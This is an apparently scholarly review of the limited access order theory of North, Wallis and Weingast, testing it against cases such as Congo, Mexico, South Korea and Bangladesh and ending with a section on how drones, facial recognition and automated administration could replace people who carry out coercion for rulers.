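The colonies were further still from open access. North and colleagues treat the East India Company's loss of its trading monopolies in 1813 and 1833 as a step towards openness, but the company went on governing much of India until 1858, with its own army of more than 200,000 soldiers. In 1881 France protected public meetings at home and gave officials in Algeria powers to punish Muslim subjects without an ordinary trial. North and colleagues doubt that empire did much to shape nineteenth-century institutions. Even if they are right, Britain and France ran open access orders for some of their subjects and limited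 access orders for many others.

### Disputes over dates and causes

Historians disagree about when the French transition ended. North and colleagues note that scholars date modern French parties variously to the 1870s, the 1880s and the 1900s, and they choose the late 1870s and early 1880s. But French law did not give people a general right to form associations until 1901. Before then, groups of more than twenty people usually needed official permission, even if the government rarely enforced the rule.

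The other dates are less clear-cut than the account implies. New York let small manufacturing companies incorporate under a general law as early as 1811. For British politics before 1832, North and colleagues rely heavily on the historian Lewis Namier, who found little real party organisation. Frank O'Gorman (1989) later argued that voters in this period were more active and partisan than such accounts suggest.

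The causes of the 1832 act matter more, because Acemoglu and Robinson attribute such reforms to fear of revolution, while North and colleagues call the act a bargain within the elite. The distribution of seats supports North and colleagues. But Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck (2015) counted farm workers' riots within ten kilometres of each English constituency in 1830 and 1831, and found that constituencies with more riots nearby were more likely to elect reformers in 1831. Fear could have helped bring about the reform while an elite bargain shaped its details. North and colleagues accept that popular pressure mattered in the later reforms.

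Their link between open access and growth is also uncertain. They say that none of the three countries reached modern growth rates before 1840 and that growth was steady after the 1850s. French corporations needed state approval until 1867, so general incorporation cannot have started French growth. General incorporation did not bring open access by itself either, since Germany and Spain adopted it in the following decades and remained limited access orders.

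### Wallis and North's later work on impersonal rules

Wallis soon began to change the argument, asking in *Institutions, Organizations, and Interests* (2008) when people will support a rule at the expense of their own organisation. Democrats did so when they accepted the Supreme Court's decision that George W. Bush had won the 2000 presidential election. In early 2008, by contrast, Kenyan politicians agreed to create the office of prime minister to end the violence after a disputed election. In Wallis's view, they changed the rules to suit their organisations. He suggested that this is normal in natural states, where powerful organisations constrain the rules more than the rules constrain them.

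The later work examines how societies come to enforce impersonal rules, which treat everyone the same. In *Coordination and Coercion*, Wallis and North distinguish these from anonymous rules, which let strangers deal with each other because each knows which organisation the other belongs to. For example, a medieval merchant might trust a stranger from a reputable guild but refuse to deal with a man who had no guild. Wallis and North argue that most societies can sustain anonymous rules but not impersonal ones.

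This led Wallis (2015), in *Rules, Organizations, and Governments*, to argue that a government's essential feature is its ability to coordinate people. He rejects the idea, usually traced to Hobbes, that it is the power to coerce, and defines governments as organisations that publicly signify agreements. His argument fits the earlier account of the dominant coalition, since a ruler needs willing followers before he can coerce anyone else. It also suggests why elites might let a government enforce rules against them, since impartial enforcement makes their agreements with one another more valuable.

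Wallis (2022), in *An Alternative Institutional Approach to Rules, Organizations, and Development*, emphasises default rules, which governments enforce but people need not follow. For example, the law may say that business partners share profits equally unless they agree otherwise. Two partners can agree on a 70–30 split, but both know that a court will divide profits equally if they fail to agree. The rule helps the weaker partner only if the court would apply it impartially. General incorporation fits this account well, because it made one set of legal forms available to people who then arranged their businesses in many ways.

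The revision explains more clearly why elites would want impersonal rules, but it does not resolve the question of who benefited from them. Wallis still dates the spread of these rules to the mid-nineteenth century, when the United States enforced slavery. Coordination can explain how slaveholders, courts and patrols worked together, but enslaved people obeyed under threat of violence.

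## Does sharing rents buy peace in countries today?

North, Wallis and Weingast hold that peace in most countries today depends on how elites divide rents. Recent history partly supports them. Sharing rents has kept armed groups from fighting for decades in some countries, but mostly where the deal included the people who could start a war and where they would have lost their income by fighting.

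### The nine-country project

After a 2007 World Bank paper proposed applying the theory to developing countries, specialists studied nine countries: Bangladesh, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Zambia, Mozambique, the Philippines, India, Mexico, Chile and South Korea. *In the Shadow of Violence* (North, Wallis and colleagues, 2013) presents the results. The specialists used the theory to interpret each country's history, but they had no common measure of rents or of violence potential. The cases can therefore show how a bargain worked, but not how often such bargains succeed.

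North and colleagues report that elites in these countries first shared rents through personal deals, some of which later became rules. Several countries matured by controlling violence better, making the law more credible or supporting longer-lasting organisations. But these changes seldom happened at the same pace, and sometimes a country improved in one area while getting worse in another. This makes it harder to sort countries into the three types of natural state, since a country can have the companies of a mature state and the street violence of a fragile one.

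The last chapter of *Lessons* (North, Wallis and colleagues 2012) distinguishes two problems of development. The first is to become a richer and less violent natural state, and the second is to move to open access. The 2007 paper associated the first with incomes of roughly $400 to $8,000 a head and the second with roughly $8,000 to $35,000. North and colleagues give priority to the first, which for a country like Congo means coming to resemble Mexico or Zambia. They argue that donors have mostly worked on the second by promoting open markets, elections and secure property rights in countries where elites keep the peace by limiting competition. Such reforms often fail and sometimes make violence worse.

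### Congo and the price of rebellion

Mobutu Sese Seko, the commander of the Congolese army, seized power in 1965 after five years of secession attempts and political crises. He kept a well-paid presidential guard and paid ordinary soldiers badly. His rents came from copper, cobalt and diamonds, from foreign businesses that he seized in 1973 and gave to supporters, and from Western governments that wanted a Cold War ally. He moved ministers in and out of office so often that few could build their own following.

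This arrangement held the country together for three decades, but it gave most armed men little to lose. Copper output collapsed, Western aid dried up after the Cold War, and unpaid soldiers looted the capital in 1991 and 1993. *A Criminal State* (2016), by the campaign group Enough Project, attributes Mobutu's fall partly to this shortage of patronage money, which turned elites and the population against him. It also stresses his support for the Rwandan soldiers and militias who had carried out the 1994 genocide and then fled into Congo. Rwanda and Uganda invaded in response, and Mobutu lost power in 1997. The theory explains why Mobutu had become so weak, but not why Rwanda and Uganda invaded.

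In 1998 Laurent Kabila fell out with the invaders who had helped him to power, and a second war drew in several African armies. The deal that formally ended it was an unusually pure case of rent-sharing. From 2003 Congo had one president and four vice-presidents, two of them from the main rebel movements, and the former enemies divided up the ministries and army commands. Large-scale fighting between the main parties stopped. In 2006 one of the vice-presidents, Jean-Pierre Bemba, lost the presidential election to Kabila's son Joseph. The following March Bemba's guards fought the army in the capital, and he left the country.

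Fighting never really stopped in eastern Congo. *Fragile States, Elites, and Rents in the Democratic Republic of Congo*, the book's 2012 chapter by Kai Kaiser and Stephanie Wolters, describes an army that preyed on civilians and could not defend the borders, despite a United Nations force of almost twenty thousand. The government repeatedly gave rebel commanders army ranks in return for peace. One rebel group, the CNDP, joined the army in 2009. Many of its soldiers mutinied in 2012 under a new name, M23, and captured the city of Goma. The army and United Nations troops defeated them in 2013, but M23 took up arms again in late 2021 and recaptured Goma in January 2025. United Nations experts say Rwanda supported the group, which Rwanda denies.

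A deal like this rewards people for having rebelled. An officer who wants a higher rank can see that the quickest way to get one is to leave the army with his men and negotiate his return. In 2005, the political scientists Denis Tull and Andreas Mehler made this argument about African power-sharing in general. The story of the two armed neighbours has a fixed number of specialists in violence, so it leaves out the possibility that rents used to buy off today's rebels can also create new ones.

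Not all fighters want rents. *The background story*, from the Dutch research institute Clingendael, finds that many people in eastern Congo join armed groups because they see few other ways to obtain resources. Others want to protect their communities, and some join under pressure.

### Mexico's seventy years of one-party rule

After the Mexican revolution of 1910–20, generals and regional strongmen with their own followers held military power. In 1928 an assassin killed Álvaro Obregón, who had just won the presidency. To prevent a war over the succession, the outgoing president, Plutarco Elías Calles, founded a party that brought most of these men together. The party, later called the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI), held the presidency until 2000.

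In Mexico, generals received land, contracts and governorships. Unions that supported the ruling party got jobs to distribute and seats in Congress, and manufacturers got protection from imports. From 1934 each president served a single six-year term and in effect chose his successor. A faction that lost one succession therefore had a reason to wait for the next, which made the bargain less dependent on any one man. The last serious revolt by a general failed in 1938–39, and from 1946 every president was a civilian.

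People outside the coalition still suffered violence. Troops shot student protesters in Mexico City in 1968, and the security forces made hundreds of people disappear in the 1970s. After the party's monopoly ended, the arrangement also left in place the privileged groups that Alberto Díaz-Cayeros called "entrenched insiders" in the title of his chapter on Mexico.

In 2007, North and colleagues cited Mexico as a limited access order with long-term stability. The national statistics institute counted 8,867 homicides that year and 27,213 in 2011. Much of the killing was among drug traffickers, and research on its causes supports the theory better than the country's long peace does. Guillermo Trejo and Sandra Ley (2018) studied 1995 to 2006 and found that cartels began fighting each other after opposition parties won state governorships. The new governors replaced the police commanders and officials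 who had protected traffickers, so the cartels built private armies to defend themselves and attack rivals.

To separate cause from coincidence, Melissa Dell (2015) compared towns where the party of President Felipe Calderón, who had begun a military campaign against the cartels, narrowly won the mayor's office with towns where it narrowly lost. The two groups should have been much alike before the vote, yet drug-related killings rose sharply in the towns the party won. Dell argues that crackdowns weakened the local traffickers and rivals then tried to take their routes. In both studies, violence followed when officials stopped protecting an armed group's income. Neither study shows that the old protection was good policy, since it also let the cartels grow rich.

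### South Korea's way out

South Korea is one of the few countries in the project that may have left limited access behind. General Park Chung-hee took power in 1961, and his government controlled the banks. It gave cheap loans and import licences to family-owned business groups, the *chaebol*, but expected them to meet export targets and could cut off those that failed. Officers received posts in government and state companies. A land reform around 1950 had already broken up the big estates, so no landlord class remained to claim a share. Jong-sung You, who wrote the Korean chapter, has stressed this reform in his other work.

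Park's intelligence chief shot him dead in 1979, and General Chun Doo-hwan took over. His troops killed well over a hundred people in the city of Gwangju in 1980. In June 1987, when huge crowds demanded direct presidential elections, Chun prepared to use the army again but backed down. The United States had warned him against it, and Seoul was to host the Olympic Games the next year. His chosen successor, Roh Tae-woo, agreed to the elections and won with 37 percent of the vote because two opposition leaders ran against each other.

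The generals lost less from the change than it seemed, because Roh's victory put their own candidate in charge for the first five years. In 1993 the next president, Kim Young-sam, removed the members of a secret officers' club that had dominated the army. Courts convicted Chun and Roh in 1996. Kim Dae-jung, a long-time opposition leader, won the 1997 presidential election, and the army accepted him. The Asian financial crisis then bankrupted several *chaebol*, including Daewoo, one of the largest.

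In South Korea, the conditions arrived in a different order from the one North, Wallis and Weingast described for Europe. Mass elections came six years before civilians had firm control of the army. Public protest drove much of the change, as Acemoglu and Robinson's theory would predict, and foreign pressure also mattered. The bargain still shaped who gained, because the business groups were by then rich enough to prosper without the generals. Neither democracy nor civilian control of the army was permanently secured, as President Yoon Suk Yeol showed when he declared martial law in December 2024.

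### Bangladesh from 1958 to the caretaker governments

Mushtaq Khan, an economist who has also developed a rival theory, wrote the project's account of Bangladesh. *Bangladesh* (Khan 2010), an early version of his chapter, divides the country's history into four phases.

| Phase | Who held force | Who got the main rents | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958–71, as East Pakistan | An army drawn largely from West Pakistan | A few business families, almost none of them Bengali | War of independence |
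| 1972–75 | The army, a ruling-party paramilitary force and armed gangs | Supporters of the ruling Awami League | Officers killed the president |
| 1975–90 | The army, under two generals in turn | Politicians whom the generals recruited one by one | The army refused to shoot protesters |
| From 1990 | Rival parties able to fight in the streets, with the army in the background | Whichever party won the last election | Still continuing in 2010 |

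In the first phase the generals relied on force to keep most politicians away from the rents. By the late 1960s eighteen business groups controlled 35 percent of Pakistan's industrial assets. The generals also gave something to about 80,000 elected village representatives, hoping to use them as a counterweight to politicians in the towns. But when protests grew, many of the representatives joined them. In the 1970 election the Awami League, an East Pakistani party, won a majority in the national parliament. The army responded with a massacre, and the east became independent with India's help. Khan argues that the generals misjudged how much violence the people they had excluded could organise.

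Bangladesh's new rulers made the opposite mistake. They nationalised factories until the state held 92 percent of the assets of modern industry, and public employment grew from 450,000 to over 650,000 between 1971 and 1973. Supporters seized houses and businesses that Pakistanis had left behind. There still was not enough for everyone who had fought for independence or claimed to have. In 1975 President Sheikh Mujibur Rahman turned the country into a one-party state to regain control of the rents. Politicians outside his circle feared they would always be minor members of the single party, with no other to join. Army officers assassinated him that August.

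Khan concludes from this failure that one-party rule needs either a leader with enough money and soldiers to impose his choices, as in some oil states, or an organisation that offers its members a believable career. Mujib had neither, which helps to explain why he fell within months while the Soviet and Chinese parties lasted.

The two generals who ruled for most of the next fifteen years bargained with politicians individually. They let opposition parties exist, so a politician could show how many followers he had before negotiating what he would get for his support. But the generals kept the top job, which eventually united the other parties against them. In 1990 the second general, Hussain Muhammad Ershad, lost power when his army would not fire on thousands of demonstrators.

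From then on the Awami League and its main rival, the Bangladesh Nationalist Party or BNP, took turns in office. Khan sees their elections as a test of how many people each side could mobilise, since their policies hardly differed. A party accepted defeat only if it believed that the government had not used the police and officials to change the result. A calculation of this reference's own shows why this matters. Suppose a party earns 10 in each term in office and 1 in each term out of it, and values the next term at 0.6 of the present one. If each side wins half of all elections, a party that loses today can expect

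1 + 0.6 × 5.5/(1 − 0.6) = 9.25.

If the winner can rig every later election, losing is worth only 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5. A party that could get 6 by fighting will accept defeat if later elections are fair but not if the winner can rig them. The winner is still tempted to rig them, because office is worth 25 with rigging and about 18 without it.

In 1996 Bangladesh's parties agreed that a neutral caretaker government, led by the most recently retired chief justice, would run each election. This worked twice. Before the next election the BNP appeared to be changing judges' retirement dates so that the judge it preferred would lead the caretaker government, and months of street fighting followed. In January 2007 the army backed a takeover by officials, who ruled for two years and arrested the leaders of both parties and hundreds of businessmen on corruption charges. Nearly all the cases failed,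 and investors' confidence collapsed. Khan uses this episode to support the project's main lesson, since the officials had treated political violence as a corruption problem instead of asking how each party could trust elections run by the other.

### The fall of Sheikh Hasina

Sheikh Hasina, Mujib's daughter, led the Awami League back to office in 2009. Khan wrote in 2010 that her government might abolish the caretaker system and that doing so without agreement would cause a new crisis. The government abolished the system in 2011. The BNP boycotted the elections of 2014 and January 2024, and observers and opponents disputed the 2018 election.

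Hasina contained the opposition for more than a decade, but the crisis that ended her rule began with students. The state had long reserved 30 percent of its jobs for the families of people who fought for independence in 1971, a cause closely tied to the Awami League. The government dropped the quotas for senior grades after protests in 2018, but the High Court reinstated them in June 2024. A secure state job is a rent in the strict sense, and many graduates saw the quota as a privilege for the ruling party's supporters. The Supreme Court cut the quota for these families to 5 percent on 21 July. By then the police had killed many protesters, and the movement had turned against the government. UN Geneva's *Bangladesh protests probe reveals top leaders led brutal repression* (2025) traces the wider anger to corrupt politics and the inequality it had produced.

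The United Nations human rights office (OHCHR 2025) estimates that as many as 1,400 people died between 1 July and 15 August, most of them shot by the security forces. The police reported that 44 of their officers had died. According to BenarNews' *UN Bangladesh report*, political leaders directed the use of deadly force despite concerns raised by senior security officials.

The government had declared a curfew and sent in the army in July. Reuters reported that on the night of 4 August the army chief, General Waker-uz-Zaman, and his generals decided that their troops would not fire on civilians to enforce the curfew. The next day crowds marched into the capital, soldiers let most of them pass, and Hasina flew to India. Waker-uz-Zaman announced her resignation on television. He had not obeyed her even though he was related to her by marriage and she had appointed him only weeks earlier.

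Money may have played a part. Bangladesh's army earns a good deal from United Nations peacekeeping, and Khan noted that this work had already brought it close to foreign governments by 2007. Volker Türk, the head of the UN human rights office, told the BBC in 2025 that his office had warned the army it could lose this role if it joined in the repression. The army said it knew of no such message. If Türk is right, a rent did restrain the army, but it came from abroad and kept the army from defending the government.

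The army's refusal can also be explained without rents. Many soldiers did not want to shoot people like themselves, and officers could see that the government might fall anyway. The episode also fits poorly with a theory about bargains among armed elites, because the people who started it were unarmed and outside the coalition. The army's refusal was decisive, as in 1990, but the crowds forced the army to choose.

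### Does power-sharing prevent new civil wars?

Statistical studies can show whether these cases are typical. Caroline Hartzell and Matthew Hoddie (2003) examined 38 civil wars that ended through negotiation between 1945 and 1998. They found that peace was more likely to last when the agreement divided more of four kinds of power: political, military, territorial and economic. The theory predicts this, but 38 wars is a small sample, and a signed agreement may never take effect.

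Anna Jarstad and Desirée Nilsson (2008) therefore studied whether the parties kept their promises, using 83 agreements from 40 conflicts between 1989 and 2004. Peace was more likely to last where the parties carried out their military and territorial promises. Carrying out promises to share political office made no clear difference. Perhaps this is because cabinet posts are easy to grant and take back, whereas rebels who merge their army with the government's cannot quickly get it back. Bemba's vice-presidency, which ended with one election, fits that explanation.

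Neither result shows cause and effect, because enemies who already trust each other somewhat will find it easier to sign and honour a detailed agreement, and they might have kept the peace without it.

Other research looks at who is inside the government rather than at peace agreements. Lars-Erik Cederman, Andreas Wimmer and Brian Min (2010) recorded which ethnic groups had access to state power worldwide from 1946 to 2005. Groups without access were more likely to rebel, especially if they had recently lost it and could mobilise many people. Philip Roessler (2011) found that African rulers who excluded rival groups faced more civil wars, but those who included them gave their rivals the means to carry out a coup. A ruler can therefore choose exclusion even when he knows it risks a rebellion in a distant province, because a rebellion takes longer than a coup to threaten the palace. Laurent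 Kabila seems to have made this choice when he broke with his Rwandan allies in 1998.

Sharing office can also make governments more corrupt. *Profits from Peace* (Haass and Ottmann 2017) links power-sharing after civil wars to higher corruption. North and colleagues would expect this, since they regard corruption as part of what a society must accept to get peace. The finding does not show that peace was worth the added corruption.

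### Do resource rents calm or feed conflict?

Minerals and oil are the rents that armed groups can most easily take from one another. Nicolas Berman and colleagues (2017) divided Africa into squares about 55 kilometres wide and matched the mines of 14 minerals with violent events from 1997 to 2010. They compared squares with and without a mine when a world price rose, because world prices change for reasons that have little to do with fighting near any one mine. They found that violence increased around the mines, and they estimate that the rise in mineral prices could account for up to a quarter of the average level of violence in African countries over the period.

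The effect of a price change on violence depends on the product. Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas (2013) studied Colombian municipalities during the country's civil war. When coffee prices fell by about two-thirds after 1997, violence rose more in the places that grew coffee. When oil prices rose, violence increased more in the places that produced oil. Coffee employs many people, so a high price makes it more expensive to recruit them as fighters. Oil employs few, so a high price mainly makes the territory more valuable to capture. These findings broadly fit the earlier contrast between an oil well and a trading network.

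Yet some oil states are very peaceful. Matthias Basedau and Jann Lay (2009) found that countries with high oil income per head had less civil war, even though heavy dependence on oil could raise the risk. The richest of them combined generous public spending with large security forces and, often, protection by a foreign power. Governments with this much oil income can pay both supporters and soldiers, which Mobutu could not do once his copper income collapsed. Because these oil states spend on both, it is hard to tell whether rents buy consent or simply pay for repression.

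Evidence at a smaller scale comes from eastern Congo, where Raúl Sánchez de la Sierra (2020) compared how armed groups responded when the prices of two minerals rose. Coltan, an ore used in electronics, is bulky and hard to hide. When its price jumped, armed groups settled at the mines, protected them and taxed the output, much like Olson's stationary bandit. Gold is easy to hide, so when its price rose, they settled in the villages where miners spent their earnings and taxed people there. Households were better off under such a group than without one. High prices drew armed groups in but also gave them a reason to impose some order, so counting violent events can miss part of the effect of rents.

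### Which groups hold power, and what do they receive?

Khan's own theory, the political settlements approach, starts from these differences. Gray quotes him defining a settlement as a "combination of power and institutions that is mutually compatible" and can last. He agrees with North and colleagues, who acknowledge his influence, that peace breaks down when incomes no longer match power. They disagree about where power comes from. North and colleagues emphasise personal ties among elites and the rise of impersonal rules, while Khan emphasises the economy. A poor country has few profitable businesses to tax, so its state cannot afford to enforce formal rights, and powerful people protect their incomes through patrons and followers. In a rich country, taxes on profits fund the state that protects those profits. On this view, impersonal rules are more a result of capitalist growth than its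 cause.

Khan distinguishes between kinds of rent because a rent that keeps the peace can still ruin an economy. Pakistan's favoured industrialists sometimes made profits of 50 to 100 percent a year in the 1950s, but the state could not withdraw support from firms that failed to become competitive, because politicians protected them. Bangladesh's clothing industry received a better kind of rent by accident. From 1974 an international agreement limited clothing exports from established producers such as South Korea but not, at first, from Bangladesh. Daewoo, whose exports faced these limits, went into business with the Bangladeshi firm Desh in 1979 and trained 130 of its staff. By the end of the 1980s, 115 of them had started their own clothing firms. By 2005 the industry had about 3,500 firms and two million workers.

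Nobody expected this advantage to last, and local politicians had no control over who received it, so firms had to learn quickly. By the time the United States imposed quotas on Bangladesh in 1985, the industry could survive them. *Political Settlement Dynamics in a Limited-Access Order*, a study of Bangladesh, points out that growth rose from 4.8 to 6.5 percent between 2001 and 2006, although Transparency International ranked the country as the most corrupt in the world for five years running.

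Gray agrees that controlling violence matters but objects to the goal North and colleagues set. North and colleagues describe big companies in open access orders as only marginally involved in politics, so that economic power hardly affects political decisions. Gray answers that patents and limited liability are also privileges created by governments, and that multinational companies shape trade rules in their own favour. The theory therefore compares real poor countries with an idealised rich one. She also argues that it leaves out how rich countries wage war and intervene in poor ones. The cases support this last point, since outsiders helped to decide the result in Congo, South Korea and Bangladesh.

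Gray's most serious worry is that donors who put peace among elites first could justify supporting almost any repressive government that keeps its generals content. Mexico's long peace included the shootings of 1968, and Hasina's government looked stable until a few weeks before it fell. Gray thinks the theory counts violence between elites but largely ignores violence by elites against everyone else.

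### Could the theory be shown wrong?

North and colleagues have partial answers to these objections. To the charge that they idealise rich countries, they can reply that open entry wears rents away. They say that limited access orders range from failed states to long-stable ones, so two countries in the same category need not be alike. They present their advice as a way to reduce violence and poverty, not as a defence of the rulers. This last answer is the weakest, because they have no measure of which privileges prevent a war.

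Gwendoline Promsopha and Antoine Vion (2017), in a critical application of North and colleagues' theory, describe Thailand as caught in a "limited order trap". The country has large private companies, a stock exchange and a long record of growth, yet its army has carried out about a dozen successful coups since 1932, the latest in 2014. North and colleagues can point out that Thailand lacks consolidated control of its military, but that does not explain why a business elite with so much to lose has put up with it. Most Thai coups have killed few people and left big companies alone. Cox and colleagues expect a complex economy to deter fighting once a country escapes the violence trap, but it may deter civil war without deterring a quick seizure of the capital.

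The theory of North and colleagues can describe every case after the event, so fitting past cases does not test it. If a country is peaceful, a follower can say that its rents match its balance of force, and if war breaks out, that they no longer matched. Khan's approach has the same problem, because the usual evidence of a group's power is that it won. Gray adds that North and colleagues treat threatened and actual violence as much the same, so even a quiet country can count as evidence that violence is being contained.

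Evidence could refute the theory, provided researchers measure strength and income before the fighting starts. Armed groups whose income is low relative to their strength should rebel more often than others. Research on excluded ethnic groups supports this, although it is not a direct test because access to office is only a rough stand-in for income. Taking protection away from an armed group should increase violence, as it did in Mexico. Rents that war would destroy should keep the peace better than rents that a winner can take over, and the comparison of coffee and oil suggests that they do.

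The weakest claim is that ordinary people matter mainly as followers of rival elites. In South Korea in 1987 and in Bangladesh in 1990 and 2024, large crowds forced commanders to decide whether to shoot, and the governments gave way when the soldiers held back.

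## How far can machines replace the people who carry out coercion?

Rulers would have less to fear from soldiers who hold back, as they did in Bangladesh in 2024, if machines could do the soldiers' work. But a ruler depends on several kinds of people, not only soldiers:

- Soldiers fight armed rivals and, as a last resort, crowds.
- Police patrol the streets, guard buildings and make arrests.
- Watchers and censors find out who is organising and stop them from reaching other people.
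- Officials keep records, write orders and collect taxes.
- Producers grow, make and sell the things that pay for everyone else.

Any of these groups can limit a ruler by refusing to cooperate. The political scientist Gene Sharp built his theory of non-violent resistance on this point in 1973, arguing that a ruler's power comes from other people's obedience. Officers often refuse without open mutiny, for example by asking for an order in writing or arriving late. A ruler who can't tell a slow unit from an unwilling one will struggle to punish either. Coup plotters are even more vulnerable to refusal because they need obedience before they have any settled authority, as the Soviet officials who tried to overthrow Gorbachev in 1991 found.

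### South Korea's six hours of martial law

South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at 22:27 on 3 December 2024, accusing the opposition, which controlled parliament, of working against the state. The constitution lets the National Assembly end martial law by majority vote, so Yoon had to stop its members from meeting. According to Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025), an unofficial translation of the Constitutional Court's ruling, the police blocked the entrances and soldiers arrived by helicopter, some of whom broke windows to get in. Yoon told the special forces to "break down the doors and drag out the people inside".

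Many of the people Yoon relied on stalled or refused, and *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) describes several of them. Colonel Kim Moon-sang, whose approval the helicopters needed to cross Seoul's airspace, turned them down three times because nobody would clearly explain the purpose of the flight. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun had orders to remove lawmakers but told his troops to wait on the far side of a bridge. A legal officer in the army's 1st Corps reported that its orders were illegal, and the corps sent nobody. The national police chief sent officers to the Assembly but did not arrest the politicians on Yoon's list.

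Won estimates that Colonel Kim's refusals delayed the helicopters by 40 minutes. Soldiers broke into the building at about 00:36. At 01:02, 190 lawmakers voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon gave way at about 04:30. The delay was longer than the roughly 26 minutes between the break-in and the vote, so it may well have decided the outcome.

Other soldiers did what Yoon wanted. The Constitutional Court found that troops entered the National Election Commission, took the phones of staff on duty and recorded its computer systems. The Dong-Ilbo's *Court rejects Yoon's martial law claim* (2026) reports that their guns were unloaded, but that the court that tried Yoon held that ten armed soldiers entering an office late at night would frighten an ordinary person. A different unit was supposed to seize the commission's servers, but The Korea Times' *Some officers, soldiers resisted martial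 law orders in their own ways* (2024) relays an opposition lawmaker's claim that the unit's members passed the time eating instant noodles at a convenience store.

The officers may have had selfish reasons as well as principled ones. Semafor's *South Korea's military resisted martial law attempt* (2024) suggests that soldiers moved slowly perhaps because they knew that participants in earlier coups had been prosecuted. Officers also had a reason to stress their reluctance once Yoon had failed. But the Constitutional Court, which heard 16 witnesses, concluded that the Assembly could vote so quickly only because the public resisted and the military and police carried out their duties passively. A district court sentenced Yoon to life in prison in February 2026. The verdict on his appeal is due on 26 January 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial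 law case* (2026).

An order is more likely to be carried out if it depends on fewer people, provided they decide independently. Suppose an order needs ten people, each of whom has a 10 percent chance of refusing whatever the others do. It succeeds about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰). If machines that always obey take over seven of the ten jobs, it succeeds about 73 percent of the time. If the ten people would all obey or all refuse together, the machines make no difference, because the order has a 90 percent chance of success with or without them. The officers Won describes seem to have acted mostly on their own, which is closer to the first case, although they could all see the crowds and the news.

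### Weapons that choose their own targets

The best evidence of what armed machines do in the field comes from Ukraine. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) attributes that figure to Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister. The figure includes drones that a pilot steers by video, so it is weak evidence of how much AI does.

AI is usually used to finish an attack that a person has started. An operator finds and selects a target, then software steers the drone for the last part of the flight, so jamming the radio link no longer saves the target. Dozens of Ukrainian units use one such drone, which steers itself for the last 500 metres, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year,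 and that a human still decides when to use the technology.

Some Russian drones go further and choose their own targets. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, drawing on a *New York Times* investigation, describes an attack on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July. Operators launched about six drones, with no radio link back to them, towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front. One drone's software chose what to hit, most likely propane tanks that resembled its training images. The drone missed, hit an apartment building and killed three people. An analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, called this the first documented case of a Russian drone killing civilians with fully autonomous targeting.

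It is harder to establish how common such drones are. A Ukrainian presidential adviser, quoted in UA.News' *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets*, said Ukraine detects dozens a day in the Zaporizhzhia sector, but he is not a neutral source.

AI also helps with command. *Rusia folosește tot mai mult inteligența artificială în războiul cu drone*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, reports that several Ukrainian units are testing SPECTR, a system that analyses battlefield data, predicts Russian moves and suggests options to commanders. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as early as 2027, but nobody has shown that either army is close to handing over command.

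Drones are a poor substitute for soldiers in a city that the ruler wants to keep. A drone can destroy a fuel tank, but it can't search a building, hold a corridor or carry a lawmaker out alive. Governments can use drones against crowds, as Israeli forces did when they dropped tear gas on the Gaza border in 2018, but pilots flew those drones. A ruler who needs to arrest people still needs police, though one willing to kill large numbers of people could do more with the weapons now in use in Ukraine.

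### Watching people and finding them

Unlike the use of force, surveillance does not require physical contact. The best-known study of its effects, *AI-tocracy* (2023) by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, examines facial recognition and protest in China. It combines nearly three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019 with 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020, drawn from a global database of news reports.

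They found that local governments bought more facial recognition, and more of the cameras that feed it, in the quarter after unrest in their area. To test whether the purchases worked, the researchers used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest but has nothing to do with local politics. Good protest weather led to less unrest in places that had already bought more of the technology.

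This is fairly strong evidence that the systems helped the authorities, but not that they replaced people. An area that bought cameras may also have hired more police to act on what the cameras found. The data on unrest come from news reports, and censors may have kept more protests out of the news in the areas with the most surveillance.

The companies that won these contracts also gained, producing about 49 percent more software in the following two years. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, argues that this can become a cycle in which governments pay for better surveillance, the companies improve it and governments then want more. A later paper by the same four economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import facial recognition from China, especially in years of unrest.

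Events since the study ended show the limits of the technology. In November 2022 people in Shanghai, Beijing and many other Chinese cities protested against Covid restrictions, and some called for Xi Jinping to resign. Surveillance did not stop the crowds from forming, but it helped the police trace participants afterwards, partly through their phones, and call or visit them. The government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks.

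China also still uses many human watchers. In *The Sentinel State* (2024), political scientist Minxin Pei used local government records to estimate that about 1 percent of the population, perhaps as many as 15 million people, serve as informants. He argues that the party's organisation matters more to its surveillance than its technology does. Informants can hear dinner-table conversations that street cameras miss.

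Police forces in democracies use the same tools. London's Metropolitan Police reported that its live facial recognition vans scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and led to 962 arrests. Officers could not have checked that many faces by eye, but they made every arrest.

Censors' work is easier to automate, because it consists of reading. Chinese platforms have long combined keyword filters with large staffs of human reviewers. In 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked set of 133,000 examples for teaching a large language model to flag sensitive posts, including complaints about corrupt police and rural poverty. A language model can recognise complaints that contain no banned words, which a keyword filter would miss. It is unclear from the leak who built the system or how widely it was used.

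### Officials, hackers and producers

Officials who handle cases one at a time have many chances to slow a ruler down. Automation removes many of these chances, even without advanced AI. From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used a simple program to compare welfare payments with averaged tax records and demand money back, a check that staff had previously done by hand. A federal judge later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. Colleen Taylor, who worked on the scheme, complained to senior managers in 2017, but the program could keep producing letters without her agreement.

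Language models can now also draft decrees, summarise files and answer the public, but they would not have solved Yoon's legal problem. The seven members of the counterintelligence command's legal office who objected to seizing the election servers were telling their commander that the courts would later judge the order illegal. A confident memo from a model in favour of the seizure would not have changed the courts' view.

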